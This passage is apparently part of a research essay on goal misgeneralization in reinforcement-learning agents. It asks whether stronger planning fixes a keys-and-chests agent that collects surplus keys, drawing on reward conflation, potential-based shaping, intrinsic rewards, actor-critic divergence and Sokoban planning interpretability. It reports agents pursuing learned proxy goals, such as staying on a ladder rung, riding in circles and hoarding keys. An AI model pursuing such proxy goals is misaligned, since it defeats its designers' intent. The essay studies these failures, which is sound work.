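Blocking loops would only partly fix the corridor agent. At depth 5 it would still fetch the useless key, because being in the same cell with an extra key counts as a new situation rather than a loop. But after picking up the key, it could no longer plan to wait at the wall or walk back and forth, so it would go back and open the chest.

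Another option is to replace the search method. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) argue that Monte Carlo tree search is a poor fit for puzzles with a single goal and few rewards. They use a best-first search, which keeps a list of all unexplored options and always continues from the most promising one, wherever it is. It adds only situations it hasn't seen before, so it can't go in circles. In a keys-and-chests maze, such a planner could stop only when it had a complete plan for opening the chests or ran out of budget. A bad estimate could slow the search or lead to a plan with a detour, but it couldn't cause the planner to treat a plan as complete if it kept the keys and left the chests closed.

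More varied training can also correct the network itself. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) tested AlphaZero on a version of the game with a brick on the board. A player trained with the brick always in the same place won all 100 games against an exhaustive search in that setup, but lost all 100 when the setup changed. After training with the brick in either of two places, it won all 100 in both. The researchers suggest that the first network had memorised where the brick was, and that varied training taught it what a brick does.

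### When the agent expects more chests

The explanation so far assumes that the agent knows what is in the maze but misjudges what to do about it. The agent may instead be planning well from a false belief. The original training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key the agent picked up had a chest to open. An agent that expects this to continue might collect spare keys for chests it thinks will appear later.

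We can work out when the insurance is worth taking. Take the version of the corridor that has a second chest just beyond the first and the spare key one step to the left, but suppose the agent only believes with probability p that the second chest is there. It will find out when it opens the first. If the second chest exists, the agent opens it at step 15 after going straight to the first, or at step 7 after fetching the key. With γ = 0.9, the expected returns are:

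- going straight to the chest: 0.656 + 0.206p
- fetching the key first: 0.531 + 0.478p

Fetching the key is better if p is above about 0.46. If there is really no second chest, the agent loses 0.125 by fetching the key, but that was the right choice given what it believed.

Deeper search doesn't help this agent. Suppose p is 0.6 and the agent's value estimate is zero everywhere, so it counts only the chests its search reaches. At depths 4 to 6, it goes straight to the first chest. From depth 7 on, the search also reaches the second chest the agent might open, and the agent fetches the key. An observer would see the unnecessary detour appear as planning improved, as they would with an agent that wants keys.

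If the agent learns that there is nothing beyond the first chest, p becomes 0 and it goes straight to that chest, with no change to its search depth or its goal. The same information would make no difference to an agent that gets enough reward from the key itself to justify the detour. It might not help a planner that only misjudges the value of a spare key either, because that planner already knows there is no second chest and needs a better estimate or a deeper search.

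Even a weak belief that there is another chest can justify fetching the spare key. With the original games' discount factor of 0.999, the agent in this corridor should fetch it if p, the probability it gives to another chest, is above about 0.25. If the agent also thinks the episode will end before it can go back for a key, it would expect to lose a second chest altogether without the spare, so p only has to be above about 0.002.

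What the agent can see limits this explanation. If the whole maze is visible, the agent has no reason to expect a hidden chest, so its false belief has to be about the rules, for instance that new chests appear after it opens the old ones. The keys-and-chests game doesn't add chests, but an agent that almost never ran out of them in training had little opportunity to learn that. This could explain the finding by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that the over-collecting stopped when about a tenth of the training mazes were rich in keys. Those mazes would have given the agent the missing information. They would also have corrected a bad value estimate and reduced any reward the agent had come to attach to keys, so the finding doesn't favour one explanation over another.

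False beliefs can also enter through the targets that a planner sets for itself. Some planners use a generative model to propose a future situation, then plan a way to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that most such agents accept the targets they generate, including ones they cannot reach, and calls the result "delusional planning". Some of these targets are permanently out of reach and others only temporarily. The remedy is to train a separate part of the agent to estimate whether the agent can reach a target and to reject those it can't. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

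If an agent plans towards an imagined key or chest, more search would only improve its route to something that isn't there. The agents that tried to reach the keys in the inventory display behaved much as if they had such a target. An agent with this problem needs a way to check whether its target exists and whether it can get there.

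## If the agent is rewarded inside for keys: what deeper search does

In the corridor, the agent with a bonus of 0.5 took the detour as soon as its search could follow the whole route. The search correctly found the route with the highest total reward, but that total included a bonus the game doesn't give. The same can happen to any agent that plans for a reward different from the game's.

### Why more search leaves the error in place

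If the agent's own reward is wrong by at most α on any step and its planning is otherwise perfect, its loss has the same limit as for wrongly predicted rewards, at every search depth:

2α / (1 − γ)

Over a whole plan, the errors add up to at most α + γα + γ²α + …, which equals α/(1 − γ). The loss can be up to twice that, because a bad plan may look better than it is while the best plan looks worse. With α = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.0 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999.

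The worst case can occur. Suppose an agent can stay indefinitely in either of two places, one with a true reward of 0.1 per step and the other with none. If the agent's own reward is 0.05 per step in both, they look equally good to it, and the slightest extra error can send it to the place with no true reward. It then loses 0.1 on every step, which adds up to 1.0 at γ = 0.9. Deeper search adds the same amount to the agent's totals for both places, so they stay equal.

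A bonus for picking up keys does less harm than this, because an agent can pick up each key only once. A full planner takes a detour only if the extra bonuses exceed the chest reward it gives up, so those bonuses limit its loss. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, a planner with a bonus of 0.05 per key can give up at most about 0.35 of chest reward to collect the seven spare keys.

The limit disappears if the agent gets its reward for holding keys. Suppose it earns a small amount h per step for each key it has, and it stands next to the last chest with one key. Waiting one step before opening the chest gains h but loses 1 − γ, because the chest's reward of 1 arrives a step later. With γ = 0.999, any h above 0.001 makes waiting worthwhile. On the next step the agent faces the same choice and waits again. A planner that looks only one step ahead would open the chest, since 1 is more than h.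 A planner that looks two or more steps ahead plans to wait now and open the chest later, so it never opens the chest unless it knows when the episode will end.

### Better planning means shorter routes to keys

Deeper search does improve how the agent collects keys. Suppose a corridor has three keys, one 2 steps to the agent's right, one 3 steps to its left and one 8 steps to its right. The agent earns the same bonus for each key, and γ is 0.999.

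Suppose the agent has no estimate of what lies beyond its search. If it searches 2 to 13 steps deep, it goes right first, because that key is nearest. The next key is then 5 steps away, on the left, and the last one is 11 steps from there. A search of 2 to 4 steps therefore can't reach another key after the first, and a search of 5 to 10 steps can't reach the last key after the second. At a depth of 11 to 13, the agent gets all three, at steps 2, 7 and 18. At a depth of 14, it finds a plan that reaches all three keys within its search, so it goes left first and gets them at steps 3, 8 and 14.

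Planning also affects the order in which the agent collects keys and opens chests. Opening the last chest ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more key bonuses. A short search misses this because it doesn't extend to the keys that would be lost. A search that covers the whole episode will leave the last chest until the end if the bonuses are worth the delay. Langosco and colleagues' agent behaved this way in the test mazes, although it had no planner whose search could be deepened.

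### When the agent can earn the reward again and again

The worst results come from subgoals that an agent can return to. Marklund and colleagues studied this in a paper about rewards that people design or that a program learns from people's choices. They focus on reward functions that mix up r, the reward a situation brings by itself, with V*, its value, meaning how much reward above the average an agent can expect from then on if it acts perfectly.

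A wrong reward function r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the wrong reward is nine parts reward and one part value.

Their example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The agent gets 0 for each step in the common state, −1 for each step at the instrumental goal and a large reward M at the terminal goal. In each state it can stay or move. A move out of the common state succeeds with a small probability ε on each try and takes the agent to the instrumental goal. A move from there always succeeds and takes it to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state.

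With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better.

Suppose the agent's own reward for the instrumental goal is 1 instead of −1, and its other rewards are correct. If it always moves, it gets 21 by its own reward every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. If it stays at the instrumental goal, it gets 1 per step. An agent that maximizes its own reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy in this example can get. The same would happen if its own reward for the instrumental goal were only 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal.

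The same happens with a mixture that fits the definition exactly. In this example, the instrumental goal's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's, because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step from the big reward. A reward function with β = 0.05 still gives the right behaviour, but when β is above about 0.061, the agent stays at the instrumental goal forever.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, even with the slightest conflation, an agent that perfectly maximizes the wrong reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For β = 0.1, the reward M must exceed 900, although 20 was enough in the calculation above, so the proof's conditions are much stricter than necessary.

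The researchers identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable. It must have a high-reward state that the agent cannot visit often, and a state with high value but below-average reward that the agent can visit often. The keys-and-chests game has the first property because each chest opens only once. It has the second only if the agent's reward is for holding keys, which it can do indefinitely, rather than for picking them up, which it can do only until the keys run out.

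They caution that the theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real reward functions probably won't fit their definition exactly. But they point to a case that looks similar, from earlier work that trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward function rewarded being near the goal, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

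### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

There is an important exception to all of this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that never changes which behaviour is best. Give each position s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then add the following amount to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new position s′:

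F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it reaches a position with a higher potential and pays when it leaves one. Over several moves, starting from position s₁, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] + …

The term γΦ(s₂) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₁) and the potential of the final position. If the final position has a potential of 0, every route from s₁ gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s₁), so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one route over another. Klassen (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the bonus shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, including policies that aren't optimal, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

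We can check this in the first corridor, where the agent holds one key, the useless key is two steps to the left and the chest is four steps to the right. Let the potential be 0.5 for each key the agent holds, and 0 once the episode is over. With γ = 0.9, picking up the second key brings 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.4. Each other step costs 0.05 if the agent holds one key and 0.1 if it holds two. When it opens the chest, the episode ends and it pays back 0.5 or 1.0. Discounting every amount in the same way as the chest's reward gives:

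| | Straight to the chest | Key first |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the chest | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0.324 |
| Cost of holding keys | −0.122 | −0.344 |
| Paying back at the end | −0.328 | −0.430 |
| Total | 0.206 | −0.020 |

The bonuses and payments total −0.45 on both routes, so going straight to the chest is still better by 0.226, the same margin as without them.

A planner has to search far enough to reach the point where the bonus is taken back. At depths 2 and 3 it finds the gain from the key but not the chest, so it goes left. At those depths the bonus acts like a value estimate that overrates keys. From depth 4 on, the planner goes right. The agent with an ordinary bonus of 0.5 also goes right at depth 4, but at depth 8 it goes back to fetching the key.

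The agent must also lose the bonus for a key it never uses. If the potential of the final position still counts leftover keys, an agent that fetches the spare key keeps part of the bonus for it when the episode ends. A bonus of 0.5 per key isn't enough to change the agent's route, but at 0.6 it fetches the spare key.

Training may never test that part of the bonus. In the usual training mazes there are more chests than keys and the agent can use every key, so an agent that plays well has none left at the end. A bonus that the agent loses only when it uses a key would therefore look harmless throughout training. In a maze with spare keys, the agent would keep the bonus for each key it didn't use.

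If a bonus is never taken back, an agent can collect it many times. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A potential based on distance to the goal would have penalised the agent for riding away.

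Not every harmless bonus has this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result and describes all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies in a given task. The ordinary bonus of 0.2 in the corridor is one such change, because a full planner with that bonus still goes straight to the chest. But a bonus that the agent always gives back is harmless in every maze, whereas this one is harmless only in that corridor, and moving the key one step closer was enough to make the agent fetch it.

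### Why training might produce a reward for keys

The game gives no reward for keys, so the agent would have to learn an internal reward for them in training. That reward would do almost no harm in the usual training mazes, where keys are scarce and an agent can open only as many chests as it has collected keys. An agent that valued keys would therefore open as many chests as one that didn't. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that key pickups are less sparse than chest openings, which makes them easier to learn from.

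A reward for keys can even help a planner that cannot search far ahead. For example, an agent with no keys might be in a corridor with a key 2 steps to its right and the only chest 5 steps to its right. A planner with a search depth of 3 and no value estimate finds no reward and moves at random. With any bonus for the key, it walks to the key in 2 steps. The chest is then 3 steps away, within its search depth, and the agent opens it at step 5. With the game's true reward alone, the planner would need a search depth of 5, two steps deeper, to do as well.

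Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Their agent looked for worms in a 3-by-3 grid of three dead-end corridors. One worm was always at the end of a corridor, and when the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The planner had no value estimate, so it counted only the rewards within its search. A search depth of 8 was enough to find the worm from anywhere.

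For each search depth from 0 to 9, the researchers looked for the internal reward that led the agent to eat the most worms. This reward combined eating with a bonus for moves the agent had not made recently from the same position. At depth 0 the agent moved at random, and no reward could help it. At intermediate depths, the agent ate far more worms with the tuned reward than with the true one, and in some cases it matched or beat an agent that searched two steps deeper with the true reward. From depth 8 on, the true reward was the best possible.

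This experiment shows that a limited planner can do better by its designer's standard if it plans for a different goal. But the bonus was for exploration, not for reaching a subgoal, so the experiment does not show that the different goal would be a key.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) studied a case closer to keys and chests. Its agents lived for 75,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The researchers scored them only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat, so the agents needed water to get food, as they would need a key to open a chest. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each based on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and counted how much the agents ate under each one.

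All the reward functions that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The agents with the best reward function went back and forth between food and water. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of about 0.04, much smaller than the reward of 0.5 or more that the best reward function gave for having just eaten. Some other reward functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the agents ate too rarely, which is the same mistake as collecting too many keys.

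The agents in the grid did not plan ahead. They learned from experience how good each move was, and they were limited by the time they had to learn. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that a reward for success alone would be enough if such agents had enough time in an unchanging world and a learning method that was sure to find the best policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* makes the point more generally, for all practical agents, which are short of computing power, data or the ability to represent their world.

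In these experiments the researchers searched for good reward functions by trying many of them, but training could also find one gradually. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts an agent's internal reward in small steps while the agent runs, to increase the reward its designer cares about. If a trained network contained a planner, ordinary training might similarly adjust whatever part of the network served as the planner's reward. But Sorg, Lewis and Singh built an adjustable internal reward into their agents, and nobody built one into the keys-and-chests agent, so this remains a possibility that nobody has observed.

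### The agent never got a reward for a key

The game never gave a reward for picking up a key, which is a serious objection to the terminal-goal reading. Suppose an agent has a reward predictor, a part that learns from experience how much reward each move brings. Over 200 million steps of training, its training data would include a huge number of key pickups, each followed by no immediate reward, so an accurate predictor would predict 0 for a key. The α in the earlier formula would then be close to 0 for key pickups, and a planner would have no false reward to pursue.

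The predictor might make mistakes in situations that were rare in training, such as picking up a key while already holding seven, but nothing in the training data would bias those mistakes towards keys. It could learn to credit keys if it predicted, say, the total reward over the next 20 steps, because a chest usually follows a key. It would then be a value estimate, and an agent that misused it would be making a planning error.

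Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction from psychology between primary rewards, which are built in, and secondary rewards, which an animal has learned to associate with primary ones. In reinforcement learning, the value estimate acts as secondary reward. A key would become a secondary reward because it predicts a chest. In animals, secondary rewards lose their effect unless the primary reward keeps following them, whereas the urge to explore persists without it. An agent whose attraction to keys came only from its value estimate could likewise lose that attraction if it kept learning in mazes where spare keys opened nothing, but Langosco and colleagues' agent did not keep learning in the test mazes.

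The objection is weaker for an agent without a reward predictor. If training changes whatever improves the agent's results, the agent can develop an internal reward for keys even though the game never rewards collecting them. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, water earned no points either, but the search for good reward functions still produced a penalty for thirst, because agents with that penalty ate more. Langosco and colleagues' network had no separate reward predictor, but the objection would fail for it only if the network contained something that worked like a planner with its own reward, and there is no evidence that it did. Because keys were never worth anything in themselves, the planning-error reading is somewhat more likely for that agent.

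Agents that learn their reward from people are different, because a person who predicts accurately can give credit for keys. In the common method, a person chooses the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to the choices on the assumption that the person compared only the rewards within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who also takes into account what is likely to happen next. They prove that if each stretch is a single move, both start from the same position, and the comparisons link up all the positions, the learned reward function equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

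A person who watched the agent pick up a useful key would prefer that to an empty step, and the program would learn to reward keys for their own sake. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent that maximizes the learned reward gets the worst possible result whenever M is greater than about 1.01. Marklund and colleagues say that longer stretches would produce a mixture of reward and value. The keys-and-chests game used a fixed reward function and no human judgements, so its agent could not have acquired a reward for keys this way.

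### Better planning during training and after it

If a reward for keys arises because it makes up for weak planning, it matters when the planning improves. The three-state example shows this in a few lines. Use M = 20 and ε = 0.01 again, and give the agent a search that adds up the next d rewards without discounting and has no value estimate. One agent plans for the true reward. The other gets 1 instead of −1 for the instrumental goal. Their true rewards per step are:

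| Search depth | Agent with the true reward | Agent with a bonus for the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 or more | 0.19 | −1 |

At depth 1, the agent with the true reward never tries to leave the common state, because it finds only a penalty of 1 one step away. The other agent behaves perfectly, because the bonus leads it to leave the common state and, once at the instrumental goal, it chooses 20 for moving on over 1 for staying.

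At depth 2, the agent with the true reward finds the terminal goal and needs no bonus. The agent with the bonus compares two plans. Moving on at once brings 20 and then 0, while staying for one step and then moving on brings 1 and then 20. It stays, and on the next step the same comparison leads it to stay again. Deeper search gives the same result, so the bonus that worked best for the weak planner is the worst choice for a stronger one.

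Giving future rewards more weight has a similar effect. When the agent with the bonus plans over an unlimited future, it moves on to the terminal goal if the discount factor is 0.9, but stays at the instrumental goal if the factor is above about 0.96.

So giving the agent a strong planner from the start of training removes one reason for it to acquire such a bonus. Sorg and colleagues expect internal rewards to help less as agents become less limited, and their results at depths 8 and 9 fit that. If the designer adds the stronger planner only after training, the agent already has the bonus, and the planner uses it.

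However, planning well during training doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up without a bonus for keys. In mazes where every key opens a chest, a moderate bonus reduces the agent's true reward very little, so training does little to remove one that appears by accident. The agent may also need a bonus for reasons unrelated to search. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the agent could search ahead without limit, but it could see a worm only when standing on it, and its model of the world could not keep track of where it had already looked. With the true reward it ate almost no worms, fewer than an agent moving at random. With the best internal reward it ate about 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.115 for an agent that could remember where it had looked. More search would not have helped, because the fault was in the world model.

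Further training could remove the bonus if it included situations where the bonus did harm. An agent trained further in mazes with spare keys would lose a little reward for every useless detour, so training would favour agents that cared less about keys. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, built a method on this principle. It adjusts the weight of an added reward according to how well the resulting agent does on the original task, and can reduce the weight of a misleading reward to zero. But it would not reduce the weight of a misleading reward that did no damage in training, because the adjustment depends on the agent's results.

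No experiment described here gave a strong planner a bonus that had arisen under a weak one. Sorg and colleagues tuned a separate reward for each search depth and report no test of one depth's reward at another. They did move rewards between two sets of environments, one with a dark room in which the agent could not tell two positions apart, and one with a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. Each tuned reward worked well in both. In the dark-room environment, the agent ate 0.0896 worms per step with the reward tuned to the fan and 0.0895 with the reward tuned to the dark room. That test changed the agent's surroundings but not its limits, whereas adding search to a finished agent changes the limits that its reward suited.

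## Networks with no separate planner

For a trained network with no search to deepen, "stronger planning" could mean at least four things. They differ in whether they change the weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

| Change | What it alters | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a search around the network | How the agent chooses its moves | The weights, including any error in the critic |
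| Giving a recurrent network more time before it moves | How far it works out a plan | The weights, including whatever the plan aims at |
| Training it for longer | The weights | The kinds of maze it learns from |
| Training it further on other tasks | The weights | Any error that the new tasks don't penalise |

A recurrent network keeps a memory from one moment to the next, so it can process the same image several times before the agent moves. Extra processing time and an added search both leave the weights unchanged, so they can only make better use of what the network has learned. Further training changes the weights and may alter the agent's goal as well as its planning, so if an agent stopped collecting surplus keys after more training, we couldn't conclude that better planning was the reason.

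### What an added search would aim at

A search added to the network could take its rewards from the game, but it would also need a value estimate. The obvious source is the network's critic, which estimates value while the actor chooses the moves.

The agent needs its critic only during training. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat a move that turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. The actor and critic need not agree about situations that never came up in training.

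Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It might have learned to move right or to reach the wall.

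The researchers looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of this wall, where the coin usually lay in training, so an agent that followed the critic would stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

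Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different patterns from the same data. One plausible reason is that they were trained for different tasks. The critic had to estimate how close the reward was, and the wall is a good landmark for that. The actor only had to choose a direction, which in training was nearly always to the right.

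If someone added a short search to this agent and used the critic to value the last position, the agent would turn round once it had passed the wall and stay nearby, because the critic gives higher estimates to positions back toward the wall than to those further right. A deeper search that reached a coin would count its 10 points and would probably go for it, unless the critic rated the end of the level even higher. The same network could therefore run right with no search, wait by the wall with a short search and collect the coin with a deep one. These changes would not show that better planning had revealed the agent's real goal, because the coin's value comes from the game's reward and the wall's from the critic, and the actor was heading for neither.

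An AlphaZero-style search would have an additional problem in the level with the open wall, because the policy would direct the search to the right and the critic would assign low values to everything it found there.

Langosco and colleagues did not compare the actor and the critic for the keys-and-chests agent, so the error could come from either. If the critic overrates spare keys, the agent would still collect too many with a short search, whatever the actor had learned. If the critic has learned that a fourth key is worth nothing when there are three chests, even a one-step search might end the over-collecting. An experimenter would probably take that as support for the planning-error reading, although the actor might have sought keys regardless of their value. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

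### More time to think

Extra time helps only a network with a memory, and the keys-and-chests agent had none. If an experimenter held it still for five steps, it would compute the same move probabilities at each step.

The best evidence about extra time comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that plays Sokoban very well. It has no separate world model or search, and it learns from reward alone. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The standard version updates this memory three times for every move, and each update is called a tick.

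A network could play well by relying on a large collection of rules of thumb, so good play doesn't prove that it plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC agent for evidence that it forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that they influence what it does.

They began with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For every square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's memory as input than with the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

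When the researchers drew these predictions on the board, they saw several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network started on an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, then altered the agent's memory so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route was marked. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long walking route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and the long box-pushing route in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of a similar size had the same effect in 27.8 per cent of walking attempts and 4.1 per cent of box-pushing attempts.

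Bush and colleagues also gave the agent extra time by making it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which added 15 ticks. Over those ticks, the plan that the probes read from its memory predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. The ability to use extra time emerged during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps, for the first 50 million, and tested how many more levels each copy solved when it had time to think. The copies that gained reliably were those with clearly formed plans.

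In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another DRC network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold planned paths. In one, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right. When the researchers repeatedly erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

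The network starts short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Other weights then extend the pieces square by square until they meet. If a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it, so another route can replace it. When the researchers reversed this signal at a wall in one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

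Extra ticks give these weights more time to extend, erase and reconnect paths. In earlier work that Taufeeque and colleagues cite, a DRC network solved 4.7 per cent more levels when it processed the first picture ten times before moving. The network also often pauses without being forced to, and its plan changes faster during these pauses.

Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened the network's planning without further training. The network had learned on 10-by-10 boards and couldn't maintain the long paths that larger boards require. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

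This is probably the closest anyone has come to improving a trained network's planner without changing anything else. The change strengthened the weights that extend paths but not the weights that decide where paths start and end. If a keys-and-chests network worked this way and started paths at every key, stronger extension would let it plan routes to keys further away. If it started paths only at chests, and included a key only when a chest needed one, more time to plan might help it drop a detour to a spare key. But both Sokoban studies used agents that pursued the intended goal, so neither tested how extra planning affects an agent that pursues the wrong one.

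In Sokoban the player loses 0.1 points per step, so a shorter solution scores higher, but the path channels do not record this penalty. The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because the pieces of the shorter one meet sooner, and a completed path suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer route. Its preference for short routes comes from the way its search runs, and they found no sign of it in the values the search assigns.

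A preference for keys might arise in the same way. If keys are usually closer to the agent than chests, the network would complete paths to keys first, and these could suppress the paths to chests. The network would then collect too many keys without overrating them or having an internal reward for them. More ticks might not help, because the path to the key would already have suppressed the path to the chest.

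Taufeeque and colleagues consider the Sokoban network an example of mesa-optimization, since it runs a planning process that nobody built into it. That doesn't show that the keys-and-chests agent planned too. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without memory, of the same broad type as the keys-and-chests agent, but that network was also playing Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A Sokoban agent that doesn't look ahead soon gets stuck, whereas an agent that collects too many keys usually loses only a little time, so training in the maze rewards planning much less.

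### More training, or different training

Longer training can improve an agent's planning, but it corrects a habit of collecting surplus keys only if the habit reduces the agent's reward during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their keys-and-chests agents for 400 million steps, twice as long as Langosco and colleagues did. Each maze took up 128 steps, so when 1 per cent of mazes were key-rich, the agent met about 31,000 of them. It still collected too many keys, and this ended only when about 10 per cent of mazes were key-rich.

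The size of the losses explains why. A useless 30-step detour loses the agent only about 0.03 of a chest's reward, so if it happens in 1 per cent of mazes, the average loss is 0.0003, which is easy to miss among the differences between mazes. Never opening the last chest loses nearly a whole chest's reward, so the average loss is about 0.01 if this happens in 1 per cent of mazes and about 0.1 if it happens in 10 per cent.

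Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return in only a share α of the training mazes. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then falls short of the best average return by at most α. If training stops once the agent is within a tolerance ε of that best return, it can end with this agent whenever α is at most ε. The proof shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

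The share of training levels that must separate the reward from its usual cue varies from game to game. In their game Cheese on a Dish, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that nearly always lies on a dish. It learned to go to the cheese once the two were apart in about 1 per cent of mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, where the cheese nearly always lies in the top left corner, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10 per cent of mazes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin.

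Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained the Cheese on a Dish agents for substantially longer, which made them only slightly more robust. That game has no subgoal, so the result is weak evidence about keys, but it fits the arithmetic, because more training on the same mixture leaves the average loss as small as before.

Changing which mazes the agent trained on worked much better. In regret-based training, the agent practises more often on mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same network and number of learning steps as in standard training, so the selection of mazes was the main difference. When a solver calculated the best possible return for each maze and the method could also make altered copies of the mazes it selected, the agents learned the intended goal in all three games, even when only one in 100,000 mazes in the original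 mixture separated the two goals.

Without the solver, the method has to estimate how well the agent could have done, and the estimate worked poorly in the keys-and-chests game. The researchers subtracted the agent's recent average return in a maze from the best return it had ever achieved there. If the agent has always over-collected in a maze, it has no better result for comparison, so the difference is small and the method treats the maze as having little training value. With this estimate, the version that copied and altered mazes did worse than standard training. It succeeded when the researchers let it change the numbers of keys and chests freely, even if the original mixture contained no key-rich mazes.

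Agents trained only on key-rich mazes earned lower returns than the other agents in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. Further training in key-rich mazes alone could therefore stop an agent from over-collecting keys but make it worse at the original task.

Shah and colleagues saw the same effect of varied experience in their shield-collecting agents. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random, so they were probably no longer seeking shields. Only the agent trained on 25-step episodes still sought them.

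The 25-step agent had the information it needed. In training it ate some apples and got a reward for each, and never got one for a shield. But monsters were nearly always around, so an agent that always preferred shields did about as well as one that preferred them only when there was danger. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals between these two, and in the test the agent's behaviour fell somewhere in the middle. The agents trained on longer episodes may have learned to look further ahead, but 200-step training brought no improvement over 100-step training. The only thing the 25-step agent clearly lacked was practice without monsters.

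Longer training can make an error worse before correcting it. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, Tree Gridworld, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. The agent learned continuously in a world that never reset. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down almost every tree and earned close to nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. In versions where the trees could stop growing back, it cut them all down and could not recover.

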